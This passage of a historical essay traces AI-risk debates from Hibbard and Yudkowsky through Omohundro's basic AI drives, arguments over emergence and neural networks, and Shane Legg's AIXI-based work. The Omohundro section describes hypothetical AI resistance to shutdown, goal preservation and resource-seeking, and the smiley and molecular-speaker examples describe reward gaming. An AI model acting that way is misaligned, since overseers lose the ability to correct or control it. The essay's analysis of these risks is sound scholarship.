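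Hibbard's better answer was that people agree about nearly all classifications, and that a clever machine will learn to agree with them if it is rewarded for agreement. Yudkowsky had already replied to this by replacing the smileys in the example with tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!". The first layer of the 2004 design rewards the machine for agreement, so the outcome depends on what the machine counts as agreement and as a human. Hibbard thought that the human consensus would settle these questions too. Large networks have since learned to sort pictures very much as people do, so he was probably right that a machine could learn the consensus. But he gave no reason to expect that it would go on pursuing the consensus once it could manufacture something easier that scored as well.

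Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much certainty to demand. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove a machine would be friendly forever, so "'more likely' is about as good as it gets". He thought that proofs fitted badly with learning, because effective learning depends on things like random mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". This directly challenges the first of Yudkowsky's premises. Yudkowsky demanded more certainty because the AI might be impossible to correct after its first mistake, so this dispute also depends on the speed of takeoff.

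Yudkowsky also made two admissions in the emails. He wrote that reinforcement learning was not, in his view, adequate for intelligence, which left him open to Hibbard's question about why he should be afraid of it. The chapter suggests an answer, that people might combine inadequate techniques into something adequate. And when Hibbard said that Yudkowsky had surely not repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky replied that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that was correct, except perhaps some standard mathematics. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held, and wrote that it is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right.

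### Magical categories

Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) returned to one sentence of Hibbard's, which told him not to assume an implementation so poor that it could not make "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". He told the tank story again, this time warning in the main text that he had never found an original source.

A magical category, in this essay, is a concept that seems easy to teach by example because people do not notice how much they add to the examples. Someone who says "make people happy" already excludes drugged people, mannequins and smileys, without having considered them, because of everything else the speaker cares about. A machine given only the examples lacks those other concerns, and it will draw the boundary wherever its learning method happens to put it. The boundaries of words like "happy" depend on human values, so teaching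 the word properly means teaching a large part of those values.

This moved the argument further away from neural networks. A logic program with a hand-written definition of happiness would have the same difficulty, because its author would leave out the same things. The program's only advantage is that somebody could read the definition before running it, and might notice that it wrongly includes mannequins.

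Critics kept returning to the smiley scenario. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay, calls it the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and objects that such arguments depend on a strange definition of "intelligence". Hibbard had made the same complaint, which is partly a dispute about the word. Yudkowsky used "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. If the word also includes good judgment about which goals are worth having, then a superintelligence that makes smileys is impossible by definition, but a machine that is extremely good at making smileys could still exist.

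### A bank, a decision tree and a network

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used a more everyday example to argue for transparency in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a 2011 draft of a handbook chapter. They imagined a bank that uses a learning program to judge mortgage applications. The program never sees an applicant's race, yet it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If the program is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, they wrote, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor may discover that it uses addresses to mark down people who have lived in poor areas.

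A decision tree is a series of questions, each leading to another question or to an answer. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with an explicit probability for each link. Both can learn from data, so the preference here has shifted from hand-written minds to learning systems that people can inspect.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted AI systems that take over social functions to meet the standards people expect of human officials, including responsibility, auditability and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". Little of this depends on superintelligence, so someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion can still want to know why a bank refused them a loan.

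The advice works well for mortgages, because the tree tests things that already have names, such as income and address. It works much less well for photographs. A decision tree that starts from individual pixels tests whether pixel 4,017 is darker than some value, then does the same for another pixel, and a person can read every step without learning anything. Transparent methods lose most of their advantage with pictures and sounds, and deep networks first pulled ahead on these tasks.

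### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) examines which intermediate goals a machine will pursue if it has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal. The argument does not rely on any of the premises about opacity.

- It will want to keep its goal, because a future version with a different goal would work against the present one. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who changes it so that it enjoys burning them.
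- It will want to avoid being switched off, because a machine that is off achieves nothing.
- It will want more resources, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy, matter and computing power.

Omohundro argued that even a robot whose only aim is to play good chess would resist being unplugged unless its makers took special care. He listed neural networks, genetic algorithms, theorem provers, expert systems and Bayesian networks among the systems his argument covered, if they were powerful enough. Muehlhauser and Bostrom made the same point about resources in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, arguing that a machine whose final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would want the resources that people depend on.

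The argument applies only to systems that already pursue goals. A network that labels photographs does not choose actions by their consequences, and making it larger would not obviously change that. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to pursue goals more consistently, because inconsistency wastes resources, but this assumes a system that already detects waste and tries to avoid it. Whether the argument applies to a neural network therefore depends on whether training has made it a system that pursues goals. Opacity matters again here, because people may not be able to tell by inspecting the network.

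The drive to keep a goal also makes a hidden goal more dangerous, because the makers of a machine with the smile-shaped rule would have to find the mistake before the machine could stop them from fixing it.

### Which premises depend on the architecture

| Premise | Does it depend on the kind of machine? |
|---|---|
| A self-improving AI must keep its goal | The need does not. The plan to guarantee it by proof does, because a proof needs an explicit goal. |
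| Neural networks are opaque | Yes, and it also depends on how good the tools for reading networks are. |
| Evolved programs keep a goal only approximately | It depends on the method. It holds for any program that people choose by its results on tests, including a trained network. |
| Safety cannot come last | Mostly not, though how much work people would have to redo depends on the design. |
| The strongest methods are the wrong foundation | Yes. |

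Yudkowsky's preferred example supports the first row. He told Hibbard that he would rather have criticised AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's exact definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent, because it was a clear case of a similar problem. He left it out because it would have taken too much space and few academics understood it. AIXI contains no neural network and is fully defined by a mathematical formula, so a machine can be perfectly transparent and still pursue the wrong goal.

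In his 2012 reply, Allen complained that the chapter had too little about actual designs. He thought that a superhuman AI using explicit, top-down reasoning might pose quite different risks from one using implicit, bottom-up processes, and that Yudkowsky should have said whether any current work was on the right track. He also remarked that if the advice was "Don't rely on backprop!", it was "hardly news". The Toronto network, which was trained with backpropagation, won its contest that same year.

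The step from the first four premises to the fifth also assumes that a safer foundation exists and that people can make it work in time. Yudkowsky offered the chip proofs as an analogy, but he had no design for a general AI that anybody could check that way. He ended the chapter by writing that people must create AI as "the exact application of an exact art". By his own account, faster computers were making it easier every year to build AI without such an art.

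## Yudkowsky's 2007 and 2008 essays against emergence and neural-network hype

In 2006 Yudkowsky compared the old enthusiasts for backpropagation to alchemists, criticising their reasons for expecting it to work, which is a separate complaint from opacity. He developed this criticism in essays on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Most of the essays taught general lessons about reasoning, and he often used neural networks as an example of how people reason badly. He wrote much more about whether people had good grounds for expecting networks to become intelligent than about whether the networks would.

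### "Emergence" as an explanation

Emergence is the appearance in a whole system of properties that its parts lack. People often used the word to explain why a large enough network would think. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky accepted the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, but argued that "emergence" is not an explanation by itself. He thought it was fine to say that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, because general relativity is a detailed model that people can test, but saying only that gravity is an arising phenomenon explains nothing. He added that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent is about as informative as saying it isn't a quark.

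Yudkowsky had often heard people say that intelligence is emergent, as if that explained it. He objected that accepting this statement gives someone no new expectations about how minds behave. He suggested deleting the word to see whether anything changes. "The mind is an emergent property of the brain" becomes "the mind is a property of the brain", which seems to tell the listener just as much. He also suggested replacing "emergent" with "magic", which he said was the word people used before it.

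This is a good argument against emergence as an explanation, but it doesn't address whether a large network would think. The claim that intelligence emerges from neurons does have some content, since anyone who believes it should not expect to find a single intelligent neuron, or a soul. But few AI researchers in 2007 expected to find either, and the claim didn't help them choose the number of units, the learning rule or the data.

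The idea that intelligence could emerge from a large network did have serious proponents, and the best of them were more careful than the people Yudkowsky described. One was Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors working in parallel. Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, started from snowflakes and whirlpools, which follow from simple forces between water molecules, although nobody would guess it from the forces. He called it "a seductive idea" that randomly connected neurons might produce intelligence in the same way, because engineers could then wire up a big enough network and wait for it to start thinking, without first understanding intelligence. Although he favored the idea, he admitted that the concept of emergence gives a builder no guidance and no insight into why the network would work,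 which was Yudkowsky's main point nineteen years later. He also suspected that some people liked the concept because it left them "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

Unlike the people in Yudkowsky's essay, Hillis went on to ask how large the network would have to be. People memorise random syllables at no more than about one chunk a second, and a chunk holds fewer than 100 bits. Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day until the age of twenty, and forgot nothing, would know

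100 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 42 billion bits.

Real memorising seems to be far slower, so he settled on about a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. He then allowed for wasteful storage, guessed that a mind consults much of its knowledge several times a second, and estimated memory traffic at 100 billion bits a second. The Connection Machine could handle about that much, which he admitted was "not entirely coincidence".

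These numbers can be tested, unlike the word "emergence", but they don't prove much. The Toronto network of 2012 had 60 million weights. At 32 bits each, that is 1.9 billion bits, about twice Hillis's estimate for a person's acquired knowledge, yet the network could only sort photographs. Hillis assumed very compact storage, which networks do not have.

Hillis also doubted that the emergent system would be intelligent on its own. He thought it would be more like an ape's brain, and that people would have to fill it with human knowledge, as they do when they teach a child. He expected it to pick up bad ideas as well as good ones. This part of his essay has held up well, since large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing. He described the idea as a dream and said he was moved more by hope than by the probability of success.

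### What defenders of the word mean by it

Readers of Yudkowsky's essays have defended emergence in several ways. In a discussion titled *[SEQ RERUN] Dreams of AI Design*, about another of his essays, one reader agreed that the word is nowhere near a complete answer, but thought it helps by naming what a property emerges *from*, which narrows down the question of how. Yudkowsky would presumably have accepted this as long as somebody went on to ask how, since he was objecting to people who stopped at the word.

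Other defenders define the word more tightly. On their definition, a property of a system is emergent if it depends on how the parts interact and none of the parts has it. The weight of a heap of sand is not emergent, because every grain has weight. "Exclusive or", the function that defeated the single-layer perceptron, is emergent in a network. Suppose that two inputs are each 0 or 1, that unit A adds them, and that unit B adds them, subtracts 1 and turns a negative result into zero. The output is A minus twice B:

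- With both inputs 0, A is 0 and B is 0, so the output is 0.
- With one input 1, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1.
- With both inputs 1, A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is 0.

No single unit in the network can do this. Under the tighter definition, "emergent" conveys that, so deleting the word loses information. But even with the word, the sentence doesn't explain how to find the right weights.

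A stronger version of the claim about emergence holds that an account of intelligence can't succeed if it mentions only neurons and groups of neurons. Similarly, a person can't follow a chess program just by reading the states of its transistors, and needs concepts such as "move" and "threat". If that is what people mean by emergence, Yudkowsky was closer to them than his essay suggests. His 2002 theory of intelligence had several layers between code and thought, and he had criticized earlier AI research for skipping them.

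### Emergent abilities in language models

In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues gave the word "emergent" a more definite meaning. They called an ability emergent if small language models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, such as multi-step arithmetic, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, beyond which scores rose steeply. Calling an ability emergent in this sense implies that nobody can predict the large model's score by extending the curve from the small ones, a claim that could turn out false.

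The following year Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer, the model gets credit only if every digit is right, and its errors on different digits are independent. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
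|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model gets steadily better at predicting single digits but researchers count only fully correct answers, it will seem unable to do arithmetic for a long time and then seem to learn it all at once. Counting correct digits would show the gradual improvement.

The jump is still real for someone who needs the right answer, since a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The disagreement is mostly about prediction. If some gradual measure always rises smoothly beneath the sudden one, people can forecast new abilities, but only if they know which measure to watch, and they often don't know until after the ability has appeared. Yudkowsky's criticism still applies to anyone who says a model can add because "it's emergent", since neither side in this dispute can use the word to explain how the model does it.

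### Everyone's idea of a new idea

In "The Outside the Box Box" (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that people who urge others to think outside the box usually point out exactly where the outside is. In AI, he thought, people outside the field all pointed to neural networks, which they presented as a rebellion against the orthodoxy of logic-based AI, although that rebellion had been going on since the 1970s. He recommended ignoring novelty and trying to build the best possible mousetrap, which may turn out to be original, because people who set out to build an original one usually just want to look original.

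This has no bearing on whether neural networks work, and Yudkowsky granted that an old idea can be a good one. But he also mocked the idea for having been around for three decades with "Still no general intelligence," which counts against neural networks only if thirty years without success is evidence that an idea is wrong. A commenter objected that networks were already useful in many fields and that the absence of human-level AI did not discredit them. A year later, Yudkowsky took nearly the same position, writing that the failure of neural networks to produce real AI so far did not justify any particular conclusion.

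### Resembling a brain

In his June 2008 essay "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes", Yudkowsky argued against the claim that neural networks should be intelligent because they are like brains. He compared it to sympathetic magic, in which people pour water on the ground to bring rain. The units in an artificial network resemble real neurons, he wrote, "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot". He also reused the earthworm example from his 2002 paper. He argued that a network that resembles the human brain in one respect need not resemble it in others, unless it is as similar to a human brain as human brains are to one another.

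Yudkowsky contrasted reasoning from surface resemblance with the design of a computer chip. The beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, but that isn't why the chip can add. As in his 2006 chapter, he argued that the chip works because its designer understood the task. If the chip adds two and two and gets five, the designer can look for the mistake. If somebody builds a network because it is massively parallel, like a brain, and it turns out not to be intelligent, the builder has no steps to check, because the plan relied only on the resemblance.

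The weak point in the comparison is that people who trained networks could measure the error, which backpropagation requires. They could change the number of layers, the data or the size of the adjustments and see whether the error fell. They could not trace a wrong answer to a wrong step, as the chip designer can, but they could still improve the network.

Several commenters accused Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man and asked who believed that a vat of simulated neurons would start to think. He named Artificial Development, a company that had raised millions of dollars around 2003 with claims about simulating a brain, and added that such "neurovoodoo" had been popular in the 1980s. One of the objectors conceded that this was fair. Yudkowsky also said he had nothing but respect for researchers who knew that gradient descent (adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error) is good for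 some things and not others, or who modelled real neurons in order to understand them. The essay had not made that exception. Hanson objected that a similarity one person finds superficial may look causal to someone who understands it better.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject that November in *Failure By Analogy* (2008), in which an alchemist spreads lemon glazing on lead because gold is yellow too. He suggested testing a line of reasoning by asking how shocked one would be entitled to feel if its prediction failed. If Mercury turned up next July in the orbit of Mars, physicists would have every right to be shocked, because general relativity has passed extremely precise tests. Someone who reasoned in 2008 that house prices would not fall the next year because they had not fallen in twenty years would have no such right. He put this reasoning in the same class as the hope that a neural network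 would think because brains do.

Yudkowsky was especially critical of calculations of the brain's computing power. He imagined someone who counts the signals passing between neurons each second, buys a supercomputer of equal speed and expects intelligence to appear. He recommended claiming never to have seen a brain and asking why 10¹⁷ operations a second should be the right number. The Wright brothers could have answered the equivalent question about flight by explaining, even to someone who had never seen a bird, that wings keep the machine up by pushing air downwards.

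The figure of 10¹⁷ matches Bostrom's upper estimate of 1998, but Bostrom had used it only to judge when computers would be fast enough for the learning methods he had in mind. Only a comparison with brains could have justified the number, but a forecaster doesn't need any other justification. Someone who had seen birds but knew nothing about lift could still reasonably conclude that heavy things can fly, and that an engine with much less power per pound than a bird's muscles probably would not be enough.

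Yudkowsky suggested in the essay that brains might owe their abilities to the enormous amount of selection behind their design, and that neurons might simply be the material evolution was stuck with. He meant this as a reason not to care about neurons, which is fair. But the remark also points towards what later happened with neural networks. Training a network puts a great deal of selection into a design too, which is a reason to care about any material that a computer can easily shape by trial and correction.

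The commenters mostly defended analogy as a source of guesses. Yudkowsky had already allowed this for mathematicians, who can then prove their guesses, and one reader asked why engineers should not test theirs by experiment. Researchers who built vision networks did roughly that. They based the layout partly on what biologists knew about the visual cortex, and kept it because it reduced the error.

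Another commenter pointed out that simulations of the retina and of the brain's hearing areas already behaved as expected, so an accurate enough simulation of the whole brain should too. Yudkowsky agreed that this would work eventually, if the researchers were willing to run and debug flawed copies of people. But he doubted that anyone had ever reproduced a useful function of a neural circuit without understanding it at a higher level, and said he was willing to be corrected.

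The companion essay, *Failure By Affective Analogy*, is about arguments that rely on praise. Its alchemist claims that his lemon glazing must be superior because it is delicious as well as yellow. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they recommended neural networks for being decentralised, a word that sounds good for reasons unrelated to whether a program works.

### Logic, networks and everything else

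In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", from November 2008, Yudkowsky argued that it is a mistake to ask whether someone working on AI builds neural networks or expert systems (rule-based programs like MYCIN), because the two are a couple of points in a huge space of possible programs. People often asked him this when they heard that he worked on AI, and he complained that they asked it as if they wanted to know whether he was a good witch or a bad witch. He blamed marketing for the mistake, saying that the promoters of neural networks had sold them as a revolt of freedom and flexibility against authority and logic instead of explaining calculus.

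He thought the division into two camps, logic and neural networks, also encouraged a fallacy, which he named after lemon glazing. It holds that every AI so far has failed and lacked some ingredient, so an AI with that ingredient will succeed. Nobody would accept this argument for technique number 420 if a rival could make it for technique number 59,832. It sounds convincing only when there seem to be two options, so that each failure of logic counts in favor of networks. A computer with its power cord pulled out doesn't work, he wrote, but it would be silly to conclude that a working computer must avoid electricity.

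The essay is less critical of neural networks than its reputation suggests, but Yudkowsky did not defend symbolic AI. He believed that the usual kind of symbolic AI would never yield general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He said that this followed from his own view of intelligence, which he did not explain there, and that the record of past failures was not even suggestive evidence for it. Dismissing the record entirely seems too strict, since a thousand failed attempts by capable people are at least some evidence against a method, though weaker evidence if they all ran on very slow machines.

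He also considered the mathematics of backpropagation far deeper than that of programs that conclude that Socrates is mortal, and compared the difference to that between Newton and Aristotle. In the same essay, he called a neural network more "analyzable" than a logic program, because a network does its work on the chip, where an investigator can look at it. Much of the logic program's thinking took place in the head of whoever typed in "Human(Socrates)". This is consistent with his calling networks opaque, since seeing the numbers in a network doesn't reveal what they are for.

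The network Yudkowsky admired most in the essay had about twenty neurons. In a video he had seen at the first seminar of the Redwood neuroscience institute, it controlled a robot that began by walking and learned to run within about a minute. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the robot's builders, who had copied the circuit from biology, knew how the whole thing worked. Yudkowsky wrote that this is what a real biologically inspired system looks like, and that it had almost nothing in common with a network trained by backpropagation. So he did not object to neurons as such, if somebody understood what they were doing.

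His other examples were statistical. A Bayesian network is parallel, decentralised and probabilistic, like the networks the rebels admired, yet its inferences follow from the axioms of probability, as the logicians would like. He insisted that it was a different point in the space, not a compromise between the camps, but he clearly liked it. One commenter suggested that Bayesian networks might be the new lemon glazing, except that they were already 23 years old.

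He had also met someone who thought Google's Arabic translator was a triumph for the rebel side because nobody who built it spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky thought this was no more remarkable than Deep Blue's programmers being poor at chess. Peter Norvig of Google told him the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then taken a couple of steps away from it. Starting in 2016, Google replaced its statistical translators with neural networks, which people understand less well.

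In the essay's one argument about danger, Yudkowsky says that people who put off the theory of Friendly AI because AI was thirty years away were making a bad mistake, since even easy mathematics can take a long time to discover. Rosenblatt built the perceptron in 1957, and by Yudkowsky's count nobody found backpropagation until 1974. It looks so simple in hindsight that he would have guessed a few hours, or three days at most. He was talking about the time that safety would need, but some readers took him to mean that AI itself must be far off, or that it must be near.

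### The comment signed Marvin Minsky

A commenter who signed himself Marvin Minsky complained that Yudkowsky had not read *Perceptrons* and was repeating other people's errors about it. He said even networks with several layers fail at some simple-looking tasks, such as deciding whether an image on a grid of points shows one connected object or several. He admitted he had no decent proof, but thought a network without loops would need about as many layers as the grid had points. He added that physicists who show that a popular theory fails may win a Nobel Prize, while connectionists whose network fails at a task keep quiet and find another customer.

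The estimate of the number of layers is too high. Suppose that the grid is 100 by 100, with 10,000 points. A first layer can work out which pairs of points in the object are neighbours. The next two layers can work out which pairs are joined by a path of at most two steps, because such a pair shares a neighbour. Two more layers extend this to four steps, and every further two layers double the length again. After fourteen doublings the network covers paths of 16,384 steps, which is more than any path on the grid needs. That takes about 30 layers instead of 10,000. But such a network must check every midpoint for every pair, so it needs about a trillion units for each doubling. Minsky was right that the task is awkward for networks of this kind, but he was mistaken in thinking that depth was the obstacle.

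Yudkowsky replied that he had not claimed that backpropagation invalidated the book. He said it was unsurprising if nobody had trained a network to recognise connectedness, because connectedness is a property of the whole picture and most networks detected local features. He added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." People have since quoted the line as evidence that he expected neural networks to fail. He wrote it to reassure a famous critic of networks that they were partly on the same side, and he didn't say whether he thought networks were weak, unsafe or merely oversold. In the other posts he mostly argues that they were oversold, though his tone doesn't suggest that he expected much of them.

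Another commenter gave a better defence of the two camps, arguing that the division was a crude way to classify possible programs but described a real split among people. According to this commenter, AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s did not learn continuous mathematics and did not want to see it in their papers. If so, that may also help to explain why backpropagation took seventeen years.

### Building what nobody understands

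The last essay in the group, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), appeared on 7 December 2008, during Yudkowsky's long argument with Hanson about how fast AI would improve. In it, he recalled a man asking whether he was using neural networks. "I think emphatically not," he answered. The man protested that networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance of how a network works is a fact about the ignorant person, and cannot be what makes the network work.

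He then listed five plans for building AI that people had put to him:

- Buy a computer as fast as the brain and run the best neural-network algorithms on it.
- Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
- Type in a vast number of common-sense facts and let the program reason about them.
- Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
- Evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved people.

Yudkowsky wrote that these approaches all let people believe they could build an intelligence without understanding one. He added that this belief is not necessarily false, because brain scanning and evolution would work eventually, given enough resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

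Yudkowsky did not include the plan of running neural networks on a fast computer in that concession, though it is the plan closest to what happened. He did not say it would fail, and his description of it left out the training data, which turned out to matter as much as the computer. Still, a reader in 2008 would have thought it less likely to work than evolving a mind from scratch. Since 2020, people have argued about how much this counts against his foresight.

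His deeper complaint was about the field's culture. Connectionists had spent years listing the faults of symbolic AI, but he thought they never asked its supporters to explain, step by step, how their deductions would add up to intelligence because they couldn't answer the same question themselves. He expected the mystery of intelligence to be solved, as the mysteries of stars and chemical reactions had been, and the work to become much easier afterward. Hanson replied in a comment that some systems are just a mass of details that people have to master, and that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether people will find them in time are separate questions.

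The success of deep learning bears mainly on whether building AI requires a theory of intelligence. Researchers got a long way with a few general methods and a great deal of data and computing power before anyone had such a theory. That doesn't show that no such theory exists.

In December 2012, a few months after the Toronto network's victory, LessWrong members were rereading Yudkowsky's old essays. Under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2012), a commenter called buybuydandavis quoted a summary's claim that real progress requires truly understanding what one is trying to make. "No you don't," the commenter replied, because machine learning routinely produced programs that nobody understood and that beat the alternatives. This refutes the summary, but Yudkowsky had granted that some methods work without insight. He also had a second objection, which the success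 of machine learning does not answer. Even if someone did build an AI without understanding it, he told the man in the story, nobody could predict that the result would be good, and for all they knew it "would go out and slaughter orphans".

Hillis had given the objection a more precise form in 1988. He bred programs to sort numbers by having hundreds of thousands of them compete over tens of thousands of generations. They became very efficient, but he did not understand in detail how they worked. Because he had written the simulation, he understood in general terms how the programs came about, and that was enough to produce them. He also gave the example of fluids. Physicists can simulate a whirlpool with imaginary particles that all move at the same speed on a grid of hexagons, provided that collisions conserve energy and the number of particles. They don't need to model the real forces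 between molecules, but it took people who knew a lot about fluids to work out which features they could leave out.

So a builder may understand the process without understanding the product. The same is true of people who train neural networks, whereas Yudkowsky's chip designer understood both. Understanding the process has often been enough to get a program that performs well, but it gives little help in predicting what the program will do in a situation nobody tested. Hillis also wrote that if his simulation had not produced working programs, he would have had very little idea of how to fix it. Yudkowsky wrote something similar twenty years later about networks that fail to think.

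In *Dædalus*, the journal that had published Hillis's essay, the Stanford physicist and neuroscientist Ganguli (2026) wrote of today's AI that "we hardly understand how it works". He expects the physics of complex systems to help explain how large networks learn, and he uses the word "emerges" without apology. Yudkowsky also still thinks intelligence can be understood. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the companion site to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, compares people who think intelligence is beyond explanation with the vitalists, who believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life. He had made the same comparison in 2007, when he was arguing with people who hoped to build a mind without understanding it, as large companies were trying to do by 2025.

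## Shane Legg and others who bet on brain-inspired learning, 2005 to 2012

In 2008, while Yudkowsky was mocking people who expected neural networks to think because brains do, Shane Legg was finishing a doctorate on ideal learning machines and was about to start studying the brain. He told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He expected dangerous AI to be a learning system, and he thought neuroscience would help people build it.

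Shane Legg trained in mathematics in New Zealand and worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before returning to university in 2003, according to the Oxford Martin School's announcement of his talk there, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence* (2010). One of those companies belonged to Ben Goertzel. When Goertzel later needed a title for a book about AI with broad abilities, Legg suggested putting "general" between "artificial" and "intelligence". ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) adds that someone else was later found to have used the term first.

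### AIXI

Marcus Hutter supervised Legg in Lugano. Hutter had defined AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. Legg's second adviser was Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose "Gödel machine" Yudkowsky had cited.

One idea is a method of prediction from Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning. It uses every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose the data are 0101010101, a 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 20-bit program prints those ten digits and then only ones. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so the method strongly favours 0 as the next digit. If a 1 appears instead, the method discards the shorter program.

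The other idea is to plan for reward. AIXI treats the world as an unknown program, calculates how much reward each plan would bring under every program that fits its experience, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest weighted average reward. It needs no hand-written knowledge. Nobody can build it, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce an output.

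Legg used this framework to measure intelligence, which he defined, in the words that Manning's *Safe Superintelligence* quotes, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that gets 0.5 in a 3-bit environment earns 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.0625 points. If it gets 0.9 in a 10-bit environment, it earns 0.9 ÷ 1,024, or less than 0.001. AIXI has the highest possible score. The measure gives little credit for being good at complicated environments, such as human society, and the scores also depend on which programming language people use to measure K.

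Legg (2008), in *Machine super intelligence*, also studied how closely a real program can approach the ideal. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. That sequence is only slightly more complex than the program, because it can be generated by running the program and flipping each answer. A program that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. This rules out a tiny program that can learn everything, but it matters less for ordinary problems, where the data usually isn't generated to contradict the program's predictions.

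This mathematics includes neither neurons nor rules, so it didn't commit Legg to neural networks. But an agent that starts out ignorant and learns everything from experience and reward is very different from Yudkowsky's hand-written mind. Legg's thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

### Clues from the brain

After his doctorate, Legg joined the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. His supervisor there, Peter Dayan, had helped connect a reinforcement-learning method called temporal difference learning with dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons.

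In this method, a learner keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects it by an error at each step:

error = reward now + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose an animal sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. At first the animal predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. After many repetitions, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which is an error of +1, and the juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1. Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much the same way. They fire at unexpected juice, later at the signal that predicts it, and fall quiet when the predicted juice doesn't come.

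In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his December 2009 annual review of his own predictions, Legg wrote that the brain was starting to look like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He described perception and action as each having several levels of abstraction, with reinforcement learning underneath. The brain also seemed to reward itself for finding informative cues, and it switched between habits and deliberate planning. Leading researchers told him that they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years.

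A commenter who had read a fair number of neuroscience papers hadn't found anything distinctly useful for AGI. Legg replied that people had often told him reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and that the brain's use of it was a good hint that they were wrong. He argued that as such hints accumulate, the space of designs known to contain a working one shrinks exponentially. If each hint independently ruled out half the designs, ten would leave about one in a thousand. This narrows the search only for a machine like the brain, and an easier design might lie outside that space.

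Legg was much less hopeful about the cortex, which would have to supply most of the perception and knowledge. He doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be of much use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill the cortex's role within ten years, and he named deep belief networks, which Geoffrey Hinton's group had introduced in 2006, among the candidates. These networks learn one layer at a time, without labels. Each layer learns to reproduce the patterns it receives, and its outputs become the data for the next layer.

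Legg also liked echo state networks, in which the connections inside the network are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights leading to the output. He told a reader that they show how a system can compute many things at once in a "mixed up convoluted way" and still have a very simple design. He thought some of the brain might work the same way. Yudkowsky had taken that kind of convoluted computation as a reason to avoid neural networks.

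### Computing power and a date

Legg's confidence about dates came partly from a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years, as measured by LINPACK, a test of how fast a machine solves a large set of equations. He extended the line to about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The 2020 figure is ten times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain and 10,000 times Moravec's. Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More power would help with that too, because researchers could test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

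A reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so computer hardware must be on the wrong path. Legg answered that a processor's power consumption grows with the square of its clock speed. Cutting the speed by a factor of ten lets each core do a tenth of the work for a hundredth of the power, so 100 slow cores do ten times as much as one fast core for the same electricity. Neurons are very slow and very numerous, and graphics cards were moving in that direction. He had read that such cards could train large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. Less than three years later, the Toronto group won its contest with a network trained on two graphics cards.

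For ten years Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave a distribution in which 2025 was the most likely year but the average was 2028, because he put some probability on the 2030s. He was 90% sure that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

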